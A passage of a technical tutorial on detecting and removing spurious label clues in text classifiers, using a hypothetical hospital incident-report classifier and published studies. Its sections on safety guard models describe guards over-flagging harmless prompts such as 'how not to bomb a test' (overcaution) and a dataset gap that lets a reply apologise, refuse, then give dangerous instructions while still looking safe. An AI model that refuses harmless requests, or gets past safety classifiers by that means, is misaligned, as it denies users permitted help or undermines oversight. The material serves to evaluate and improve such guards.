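| SciTail | science questions, labelled afterwards | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences, labelled afterwards | 56.9% | 56.9% |
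| DPR | a program replaced a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The largest gains over always guessing the most common label came on the two datasets whose makers had asked people to write a sentence for a given label. Workers often contradicted a caption by writing that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 sentences containing "Nobody", and all of them were contradictions. Workers wrote neutral sentences by adding a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer, so about half of those with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions probably contributed to these patterns too, since their worked example turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

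Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the one-sentence classifier had labelled each pair correctly. The best model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the pairs that classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may come from hard or mislabelled pairs, but the easy pairs clearly did much to raise the model's overall score to 86.5%.

### How the clues get in

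The hospital's experts label reports that other people wrote, so the experts' writing habits can't affect the text. That would change if the team asked nurses or a language model to invent extra urgent reports. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes three datasets in which language models wrote the second sentences, and one-sentence classifiers did well on these too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI. The models seem to share writing patterns, so using several of them to write the reports may not help much.

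Clues can also arise when the classes come from different sources. If the hospital took its urgent reports from a national archive and its routine ones from its own wards, spelling, form layout and typical length could all reveal the label. The bed codes in the first section are a milder case, since the intensive care unit filed most, but not all, of the urgent reports.

A third kind of clue is added after the decision. A manager who reviews an urgent report may add a note, change its status or attach a case number, and a later export from the archive includes these changes as if they were part of the original report. This is leakage, because a new report has none of them when the classifier reads it. A test set from the same archive would contain them too, so the model would pass the test but fail once it was used on new reports.

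### Classifiers that see too little

For the hospital, the equivalent of hiding the caption is to hide the account of what happened. The team can train logistic regression on whatever is left, such as the report's length or the ward that filed it, and measure the AUC. Using the 3,200 training and validation reports in five rotating parts, with each incident kept in one part, it might get these invented results:

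| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length of the report | 0.54 |
| Ward, time of day and version of the form | 0.73 |
| First line only | 0.84 |
| All the words, ignoring their order | 0.87 |
| Full text, fine-tuned model | 0.90 |

With 160 urgent reports, chance alone will rarely push the AUC above 0.55, so length is not a useful clue here. The first line is a problem, because a classifier that sees only that line gets an AUC of 0.84, close to the 0.90 that the fine-tuned model gets from the full text. The line contains a bed code and almost nothing about the incident. Part of this signal may be legitimate, because a pump failure is more dangerous in intensive care than in an outpatient clinic. But the team can't take the 0.90 as evidence that the model relies on the description of the incident.

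The fourth row is a "bag of words", a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. A high score alone is not suspicious, because many words legitimately indicate urgency. The classifier gives each word a single weight, so the experts can read through the hundred words with the largest weights. Finding "haemorrhage" near the top would be reassuring, but a form number there would suggest an accidental clue.

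Data can contain clues to the label even when a classifier scores low on a partial input. Poliak and colleagues' network, which received only one sentence from each pair, gave every pair in SICK the most common label. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap between the two sentences strongly predicted SICK's labels. The network couldn't have detected overlap from one sentence, but it could have used negation. It is therefore worth trying more than one kind of classifier, and also features that connect different parts of the input.

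### Testing each word

The team can also test words one at a time. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic for this:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those texts with the label in question, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. The result is the number of standard errors between $\hat{p}$ and $p_0$.

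Suppose 400 of the hospital's training reports contain the word "escalated", and 60 of those are urgent. At a base rate of 5%, we would expect about 20. The observed share is 60/400 = 0.15, and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.0109. That makes $z$ (0.15 − 0.05)/0.0109, or about 9.2, which would almost never happen by chance.

The team learns that reviewers add the word to any report they pass to a manager. The manager decides that most of these reports are routine, so only 15% are urgent. A report containing the word is still three times as likely to be urgent, but reviewers won't have added it to new reports. Deleting the word would leave other traces of the review, so the hospital should use the text as staff first submitted it.

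Gardner and colleagues set $p_0$ to one third for SNLI because its three labels are about equally common. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense statements, uses the actual share of each label instead, and the hospital should do the same. If it used 50%, a word that appears in 400 reports and has no connection to urgency would have a $z$ of −18, and nearly every common word would look like a sign of a routine report.

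The formula also relies on an approximation that fails for rare words. If 3 of the 10 reports containing some word are urgent, $z$ is 3.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The exact probability of three or more is about 1 in 90. *CKBP v2* leaves out words that occur fewer than 20 times, but at a base rate of 5%, only one urgent report is expected in 20, which is still too few for the approximation. An exact test avoids this problem. The formula also assumes that the reports are independent, so the team should count each incident once, however many people reported it.

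### Testing thousands of words

If the reports contain 5,000 different words and the team flags every word whose association with the label would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, it should expect about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of words tested, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 4.6. "Escalated" easily exceeds this threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI this way and still found a very large number of associations. *CKBP v2* reports 83 associations among 3,852 words.

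Bonferroni is probably too strict for this purpose, since an expert needs only a minute to check a flagged word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It combines this correction with Fisher's exact test, requires a minimum strength of association and repeats the test on held-out data. The hospital could search its training reports and confirm any findings on the validation reports. About 133 validation reports should contain "escalated", with about 20 of them urgent, which would give a $z$ of 5.3.

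$z$ grows with the number of texts containing the word, so even a weak clue can have a large $z$. A word that appears in 400 reports passes the Bonferroni threshold if about 10% of those reports are urgent. For a word that appears in 40,000 reports, 5.5% is enough, although the word would hardly help anyone guess the label. The team should therefore look at $\hat{p}$ and the number of reports as well as $z$.

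More data from the same source makes artefacts easier to detect but doesn't remove them. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. A word starts out equally common under two labels. Whenever the writer comes up with a text that combines the word with the "wrong" label, they discard it with probability $r$ and start again. The share of texts containing the word that have the "right" label is then

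$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the writer discards half of such texts, the share is two thirds, whether the dataset has a thousand texts or a million.

### Strong associations that are legitimate

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, every association between a single word and a label is spurious. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They concede that the association helps if the goal is simply to classify real reviews. The hospital has a goal closer to this one, so it has to decide which associations will still hold in new reports.

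| Feature | Why it goes with urgency | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "unresponsive" | it describes a patient in danger | keep it |
| "escalated" | reviewers add it later | use the text as first submitted |
| bed code | intensive care filed most urgent reports | remove it and test on other wards |
| "URGENT" in capitals | the person reporting thought so | keep it, but measure recall without it |

The last row is the hardest to judge. New reports will contain the word, so it isn't leakage, and the person who typed it was often right. But a model that relies on it will miss reports whose writers didn't recognise the danger, which are the ones the hospital most needs a classifier to catch.

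The team can't make these decisions from statistics alone. Ravuru and Srivastava offer an optional filter that discards any feature found in nearly all texts of a class, on the grounds that it is probably part of the class's definition. In the fake-news corpus discussed next, this filter would probably discard a news agency's name that appears in 99% of the real articles. Finding an association in the data also doesn't show that a trained model uses it. Showing that requires the tests described in the next section.

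### Why models score 99% on a fake-news corpus

Verma's audit, mentioned earlier, applies most of these checks to one widely used corpus. The corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple word-based classifier reaches 99.1% accuracy on it, which is suspicious because deciding whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the story.

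Verma used logistic regression for the following probes. The last four rows start from the version with duplicates and the agency's name removed.

| What the classifier had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The "subject" field only, without the article | 1.000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Agency's name removed | 0.989 |
| Duplicates and agency's name removed | 0.981 |
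| Title only | 0.927 |
| 543 training articles instead of 27,177 | 0.933 |
| 100 most informative words deleted | 0.960 |
| 1,000 most informative words deleted | 0.926 |

The subject field gives perfect results because the real and fake articles share no subject values. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing these two clues would not solve the problem, because the score would hardly change. The most informative remaining words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and picture credits. The classifier had learned to recognise house styles, which are spread over so many words that deleting a thousand of them lowered F1 by only 5.5 points. Verma also repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.497, so a fault in the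 program does not explain the scores.

The probe with 543 articles needs careful interpretation, because a model can also learn quickly when the task really is easy. In sorting texts by topic, for instance, Pecher and colleagues' fine-tuned models began to outperform a zero-shot prompt after about 40 examples. Quick learning from the 543 articles is suspicious only because judging truth should be hard. If the hospital's classifier did almost as well with 50 reports as with 2,400, the experts should ask whether their own decisions are that simple.

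### Clues in two safety datasets

WildGuardMix is a dataset of about 92,000 labelled items for training and testing guard models. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built much of it by sending prompts to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the replies. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels on the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts:

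| Reply | Labelled harmful | Labelled unharmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 10,651 |
| Complies | 8,341 | 2,294 |

A program that labelled every refusal unharmful and every other reply harmful would be right 89% of the time without using any other information about the reply. With 39% of all these replies labelled harmful, the $z$ for refusals is about −83.

Most of this association is legitimate, because a plain refusal is harmless. But a reply can apologise, decline and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, and this part of the dataset has no example to teach a model that such a reply is harmful. Rao and colleagues checked their labels on a sample of 500 items, and human annotators agreed with GPT-4 about the harmfulness of replies 82% of the time. However, checking labels can't reveal that a whole kind of reply is missing.

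Feng and colleagues found nearly the same gap in another training set, GR-Train, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". They contrast both sets with Aegis2, whose makers added 5,200 machine-written safe replies that take approaches such as explaining the harm or suggesting an alternative. These additions give a model examples of safe replies other than plain refusals, but they don't supply the missing refusals labeled "harmful".

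The prompts in WildGuardMix also contain a clue to the label. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each label, giving more weight to frequent words. The five most closely tied to the "safe" label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, such as how to beat the competition, and harmful ones tended to be commands to write something. This may be a side effect of a precaution Rao and colleagues took to stop models from reacting to words like "kill". They had GPT-4 write safe prompts that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If most of those prompts were questions, they made words like "kill" a weaker clue to the "harmful" label but made question wording a clue to the "safe" one.

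Reflex-Guard is a small, fast filter for harmful prompts that classifies embeddings, much as Buckmann and Hill did. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, took their data from these sources:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13,000 from Anthropic's red-team data (attempts to provoke harmful answers) | 2,568 from three other collections |
| Benign | 13,000 from AlpacaEval (ordinary requests to a chatbot) | 2,000 from AlpacaEval |

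Because the two classes come from different collections, any difference between the collections can be a clue to the label. Ahmed and colleagues took the harmful test prompts from new sources, which guards against a model that only recognises the red-team data. But the benign prompts come from AlpacaEval in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to label AlpacaEval prompts safe and everything else harmful would still pass. Also, 800 of the harmful test prompts are in Bengali. If the benign ones are all in English, a program that checked only the alphabet would find 31% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms.

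The best version of the filter had a recall of 95.9%, a precision of 95.2% and an AUC of 0.990. A good filter could get these scores, but so could one that only recognises AlpacaEval prompts. Benign prompts from another source would help to tell the two apart. The section on unseen sources describes a more general test, which is to predict the dataset a text came from. The figures also seem inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues report that none of the 2,000 benign test prompts scored above 0.027, but a precision of 95.2% at their threshold of 0.25 means that some benign prompts scored at least 0.25.

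### Removing a clue without adding another

Deleting the examples that contain a clue can turn it into a clue to a different label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" from SNLI would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and so make it a clue to them. They suggest balancing a clue across the labels instead. For WildGuardMix, that would mean adding refusals that go on to give harmful advice, and for Reflex-Guard, taking harmful and benign prompts from the same collections.

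When suitable examples don't exist, experts can make small edits to existing texts and label the results. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong assumptions, the edited texts will be free of single-word clues if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ questions changed the label close to half the time, and almost all the associations between single words and labels disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many associations as the originals. Training on the original and edited reviews together would work better, because every word the editor left alone would then appear equally often under both labels.

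The hospital can first remove the bed codes, but words such as "ventilator" will still show which reports came from intensive care. It also needs more routine reports from that unit and more urgent ones from other wards, and these should go only into the training data. It can then repeat the check with only the ward visible. If the AUC is still 0.73, the new reports have not removed the link between the ward and the label.

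## Testing whether the trained model relies on those clues

A clue in the data does no harm if the model ignores it, but statistics about the data can't show whether the model does. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 120 urgent training reports and 300 of its 2,280 routine ones have a bed code. A model trained on these reports could learn to flag any report with a bed code, or it could learn to classify reports by the incident they describe.

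The easiest check uses reports the hospital already has. In the validation data, 100 of the 760 routine reports have a bed code. If the model flags 40 of those and 36 of the other 660, its false-positive rate is 40% with the code and about 5% without it. That strongly suggests the model relies on the code, but routine incidents in intensive care may also sound more serious than those elsewhere. To separate the two explanations, the team has to change the code in a report while keeping the description of the incident the same.

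### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. In a fact pair, the edit changes the fact that decides the label and keeps the rest of the wording. In a wording pair, the edit changes the wording and keeps the fact, so the label stays the same. The hospital's experts might write these:

| Original report | Fact changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Bed 12. Pump stopped for a minute. It is back in use." (urgent) | "Bed 12. Pump stopped for a minute. Engineers have removed it." (routine) | "Pump stopped for a minute. It is back in use." (urgent) |
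| "Syringe held 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg. The patient received it." (urgent) | "Syringe held 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg. The nurse discarded it." (routine) | "Patient received ten times the intended dose of morphine." (urgent) |
| "Oxygen cylinder found empty. A full one is now in place." (routine) | "Oxygen cylinder found empty. No full one is available." (urgent) | "URGENT: oxygen cylinder found empty. A full one is now in place." (routine) |

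A model that relies on bed codes gives the same answer to both texts in the first fact pair, so it gets one wrong. In the first wording pair, it changes its answer when it shouldn't.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts edit texts from the test sets of ten datasets, mostly in ways that changed the label. An original text and one or more edited versions of it form a contrast set. The experts worked without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. The hospital could start from its 40 urgent and 40 routine validation reports and write two edited versions of each, which would take three to eight hours at that speed.

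All the models did worse on the edited texts. These three had fairly high scores to begin with:

| Task and model | Original test | Edited texts | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim, RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The edited film reviews were no harder for people, who scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones.

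### Scoring by pair

A fact pair counts as correct only if the model gets both texts right. The table shows how three invented models might do on the hospital's 80 fact pairs. The last column shows how many correct pairs to expect if errors on the original and edited texts were unrelated, which is the share of original texts the model gets right, times the share of edited texts it gets right, times 80.

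| Model | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the incident | 74 | 68 | 64 | 63 |
| Follows the bed code | 76 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Follows a clue unrelated to the labels of these 80 reports | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

On the original reports alone, the model that follows the bed code would look the best of the three. Its score on the edited reports already reveals that it relies on the code, so the pair score adds nothing. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found the same on published pairs of hate-speech tests and film reviews, where the share of correct pairs was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two accuracies. The film reviews in the previous table come fairly close too, since 93.8% of 84.2% is 79.0% and BERT got 77.8% of the sets right. The pair score matters for a model like the third one, which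 is right half the time on both kinds of text. Guessing would give similar scores but get about 20 pairs right, while this model gets none because it gives both texts in a pair the same answer. The team should therefore report all four columns.

For wording pairs, the experts should count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose removing the bed code turns 15 answers from urgent to routine and one from routine to urgent. If the code made no difference, a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. But any deletion might affect the model a little, so the experts should also delete something irrelevant of similar length, such as the time of the report. If that changes two answers each way, the shift toward routine came from removing the bed code in particular.

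### Template suites

Experts can also test a known weakness with many short texts built from templates. The standard example is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems get wrong. From the interviews and earlier research, they built 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. Most cases come from templates with a slot for the name of a group. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped any template that produced a doubtful one.

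The tests covered two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw unit. The figures are the percentage of cases each model got right.

| Test | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
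| Hateful phrases made harmless by a negation | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

The two BERT models had almost the same macro F1 on ordinary held-out tweets, 0.708 and 0.703, so that test could not reveal how differently they classify neutral statements. They share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data. All three models' predictions seem to depend on hateful phrases and not on the words that reverse their meaning. A fourth system, SiftNinja, labeled nearly everything harmless, so it would have ranked first on a test made up only of harmless texts. It got 96.2% of the negated phrases right but caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

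Newer models do much better overall, but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) still found that three prompted models misjudged 77% to 94% of the criticism that quotes hate speech. Wang and Song reran the suite in September 2026 on four recent prompted models. All four had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) of at least 95%, and one misjudged only 27 of the 173 cases of criticism that quotes hate speech.

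Their more interesting test used 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each group $g$, they calculated how much more often a model erred than it did on the same sentences about the other six:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Röttger and colleagues had found a similar weakness in one of their BERT models. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex did not clearly reduce either gap.

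The hospital can put ward names in the slot. If the model misses 12 of 50 urgent templates when they name the outpatient clinic, and an average of 2 when they name other wards, its miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for the clinic. The sentences are otherwise identical, so differences in the incidents can't explain the gap.

Some failures on a suite are disagreements about definitions. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of those were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. Before adopting a published suite, a team should compare the suite's labels with its own guide. Suites now exist for many more languages, including ten in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) and several Southeast Asian ones in *SEAHateCheck* (2026). *SEAHateCheck* cites earlier work in which language models subtly changed the intent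 of the text when they wrote test cases that nobody checked, so the hospital's experts would have to read any templates a model wrote.

### Harmless texts with alarming words

XSTest applies the same idea to guard models. It has 250 safe prompts that contain words common in dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. One safe prompt asks how not to "bomb" a test at school.

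In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard on WildGuardMix, the dataset described in the previous section. The table compares it with two of Meta's guards and the guard for Indian languages in *IndicGuard* (2026). The false-positive rates for Meta's guards are calculated from the precision and recall that Islam and colleagues list.

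| Guard | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 80.0% | about 3% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 77.5% | about 7% |
| IndicGuard | 58.6% | 0% |

IndicGuard raised no false alarms on the safe prompts, but it missed about 40% of the unsafe ones. The guard that best balanced the two kinds of error was trained on WildGuardMix, which includes similar safe prompts, so its result may not carry over to other harmless text. It wrongly flagged 40.1% of harmless prompts from another dataset, Aegis 2.0. A version trained on Aegis 2.0 itself still flagged 16.5%, so some of those prompts must be hard to classify or have debatable labels. Even so, a low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low one on other datasets.

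*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a similar set of 580 prompts, with the alarming words marked in each to help a team see which words a model reacts to. The hospital's own set could include routine reports such as "crash trolley drawer sticks" and "dead battery in the television remote". It also needs urgent reports without alarming words, such as "patient much quieter than usual since the new tablets", because a model that relies on such words would miss those reports.

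### Searching for clues nobody suspected

Pairs and templates test only the clues someone has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, whose statistical filter the previous section described, also automates the search for clues and the test of whether a model uses them. It works in five steps.

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a one-line program that returns true or false for any text.
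2. Another language model checks that each program matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. The statistical filter discards patterns that have no reliable association with a label.
4. The system looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than for texts without the pattern. This is the same comparison as the one between routine reports with and without a bed code.
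5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The program from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model confirms that the label still holds.

The last step measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

UNMASK counts the classifier as using the pattern if the average fall in probability exceeds a small threshold and is statistically significant. If removing the bed code lowered the average probability of urgency from 62% to 35%, $\Delta p$ would be −27 percentage points.

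Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to MultiNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets from the previous section. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter, including negation and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six, though both had trained on the same data. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. A strong association in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned it.

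On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 words and phrases with strong associations and found that BERT depended on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task measures words of praise. The result also follows from how the test works, because an edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the praise must replace it with something similar. A model that simply counts words of praise would therefore pass.

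The edits are fairly reliable, and 94 of a sample of 100 kept their label. But an edit can't hold everything else in a text constant, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so $\Delta p$ may exaggerate the effect of any one of them. UNMASK also can't find a clue that no short program can express, such as the house styles in Verma's fake-news corpus. If the hospital uses UNMASK, it should run the language models on its own machines, because they process the reports. For the bed code, the hospital needs only step 5, and its experts can make the edits by hand.

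Such clues also affect deployed safety models. Feng and colleagues found that guard models trained on data with a skewed refusal label inherited the skew, and that the effect was generally stronger in smaller models.

### Attribution methods

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Some use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Others delete parts of the text and measure how the output changes. SHAP, a widely used method, averages a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. The scores are often shown by highlighting words, which makes them easy to read but can lead people to trust them too much.

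*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains how these methods can mislead. A model's response to a tiny change in its input may not match the effect of removing a word, and deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data. A model's written explanation also isn't guaranteed to reflect the computation that produced its answer.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports this caution. It compared attribution scores for a model's internal features with the effects of altering those features. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably indicate its direction. Methods that build on deliberate edits do better. In a small test, one such method, from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), flagged 73.8% of cases in which a classifier of images and text followed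 a planted text clue, with no false alarms.

Researchers in that experiment knew what they had planted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) addressed the harder case, in which the user doesn't already suspect the clue, and found that explanations may fail to reveal it. If explanations highlight the bed code in many reports, the hospital has a good reason to delete the code and measure the change. It should do the same if the code is in the data but never highlighted, because the model may still rely on a clue that gets a low score.

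### Rebalancing and reweighting

If the tests confirm that the model uses bed codes, the most direct repair is to balance the training data, as the previous section suggested. Only 20 of the hospital's urgent training reports have no code, so without new reports, four equal groups (urgent and routine, with and without a code) could have only 20 reports each. The hospital would keep 80 of its original 2,400 reports. Reweighting keeps every report and makes those 20 count more, but the model may then memorise them.

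Rebalancing can work well with more data. CivilComments has about 269,000 online comments for training, and comments that mention some groups of people are more often labeled "toxic". Ravuru and Srivastava balanced the data on nine clues that UNMASK had found and retrained only BERT's classification layer. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and group where the model does worst, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

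The same repair didn't help on MultiNLI, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. A form of reweighting did better there, raising BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test in which word overlap is misleading and lowering it by at most 1.2 points on ordinary pairs. On CivilComments, that reweighting method brought worst-group accuracy to only 64.7%. The hospital can't tell from these results which repair would suit its reports, so it would have to try both.

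Repairs can also reduce false alarms while increasing misses. In a test of a related method on CivilComments, balancing on UNMASK's clues instead of single words made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. A similar change would leave the hospital worse off, and a single accuracy figure could hide it.

Some methods don't require anyone to name the clue. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that this raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 53.3% to only 55.6%, and that a similar method lowered it to 49.4%. In a small dataset, the examples the first model gets wrong will also include mislabelled ones, which then get extra weight too.

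### Adding counterfactual and more varied examples

Another repair adds counterfactual examples, which are edited versions of existing examples, to the training data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested how far the benefit of these examples extends. They trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs from SNLI plus 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

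| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs edited by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Pairs edited by replacing words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Both types of edit in the table helped on tests of the same type and hurt on the other two. But training on inserted words also helped on tests with deleted words, and a third, broader type of edit, replacing short phrases, helped on inserted and replaced words but not on tests of its own type. Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple mathematical model. Several facts may decide a label, and if the edits change only one of them, the others stay the same while the label flips. The trained model then learns to ignore those others, as it would a real artefact. If the label in all the hospital's pairs depended on whether engineers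 had removed a device, the model might learn little more than to look for "removed". Using more types of edit improved accuracy on another dataset. The edited SNLI data also strengthened two known artefacts, negation and word overlap.

Other evidence on this repair is mixed. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that training on edited pairs raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a different dataset from 67.9% to 71.0% but lowered it on the original test from 83.8% to 80.2%. Part of such a gain may come from having more examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found edited pairs no better than a similar amount of ordinary new data. In *CATfOOD* (2023), edits written by language models improved question answering on several other datasets without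 hurting the original one, though the best way to generate them varied by dataset. For the hospital, pairs are probably more valuable as a test than as training data, unless it can't get ordinary reports in which bed codes don't predict urgency.

For guard models, more varied safe examples seem to help. Feng and colleagues tested two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, which includes added safe replies, and found them much less affected by the refusal skew. These guards differ from the others in more than their data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

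### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the text, so training teaches it little more once a shortcut fits most of the training texts. A generative classifier instead learns the probability of the text given the label, so it has to account for every word. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

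Li and colleagues put a special token for the class at the start of each training text and trained a language model to predict the rest. To classify a new text, the program runs the model once with each class token and compares how probable the text is under each. If 5% of reports are urgent, a report has to be 19 times as probable under "urgent" as under "routine" before the model gives it an even chance of being urgent.

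On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, a loss few teams would accept. Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a fine-tuned model. Ravuru and Srivastava's fine-tuned BERT did better on both measures after rebalancing, although the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. On simulated data, neither kind of classifier was better in every case, and the generative one lost its advantage when the features that should decide the label became less reliable.

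### Removing the clue when the model is in use

If the team knows what the clue is, it may not need to retrain the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that creates a version of each new text for every possible value of the clue, then averages the model's predictions across those versions. The hospital would run the model on each report once with a bed code and once without.

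In the hospital's training data, the odds of urgency are 100 to 300 with a code and 20 to 1,980 without, a ratio of 33. If the code and the incident were unrelated among reports with the same label, an ideal model trained on these data would multiply the odds by 33 for any report with a code. Averaging the predictions with and without the code gives every report the same mixture of the two. Matton and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like these, a simple average ranks texts as well as the best possible model that ignores the clue. The averaged probabilities are generally inaccurate, so the hospital would have to reset its threshold. In tests on two classification tasks, their full method often came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data, but it can't correct for clues nobody has identified.

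### New pairs for the repaired model

The team can't judge a repair with the pairs that led to it. If the team chose the repair because the model failed on those 80 pairs, they have become validation data. If it trained the model on them, a high score may only mean that the model has learned that type of edit. Joshi and He's model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs with inserted words but 55.0% on negation, so whether the repair looked successful would have depended on which type of edit was tested.

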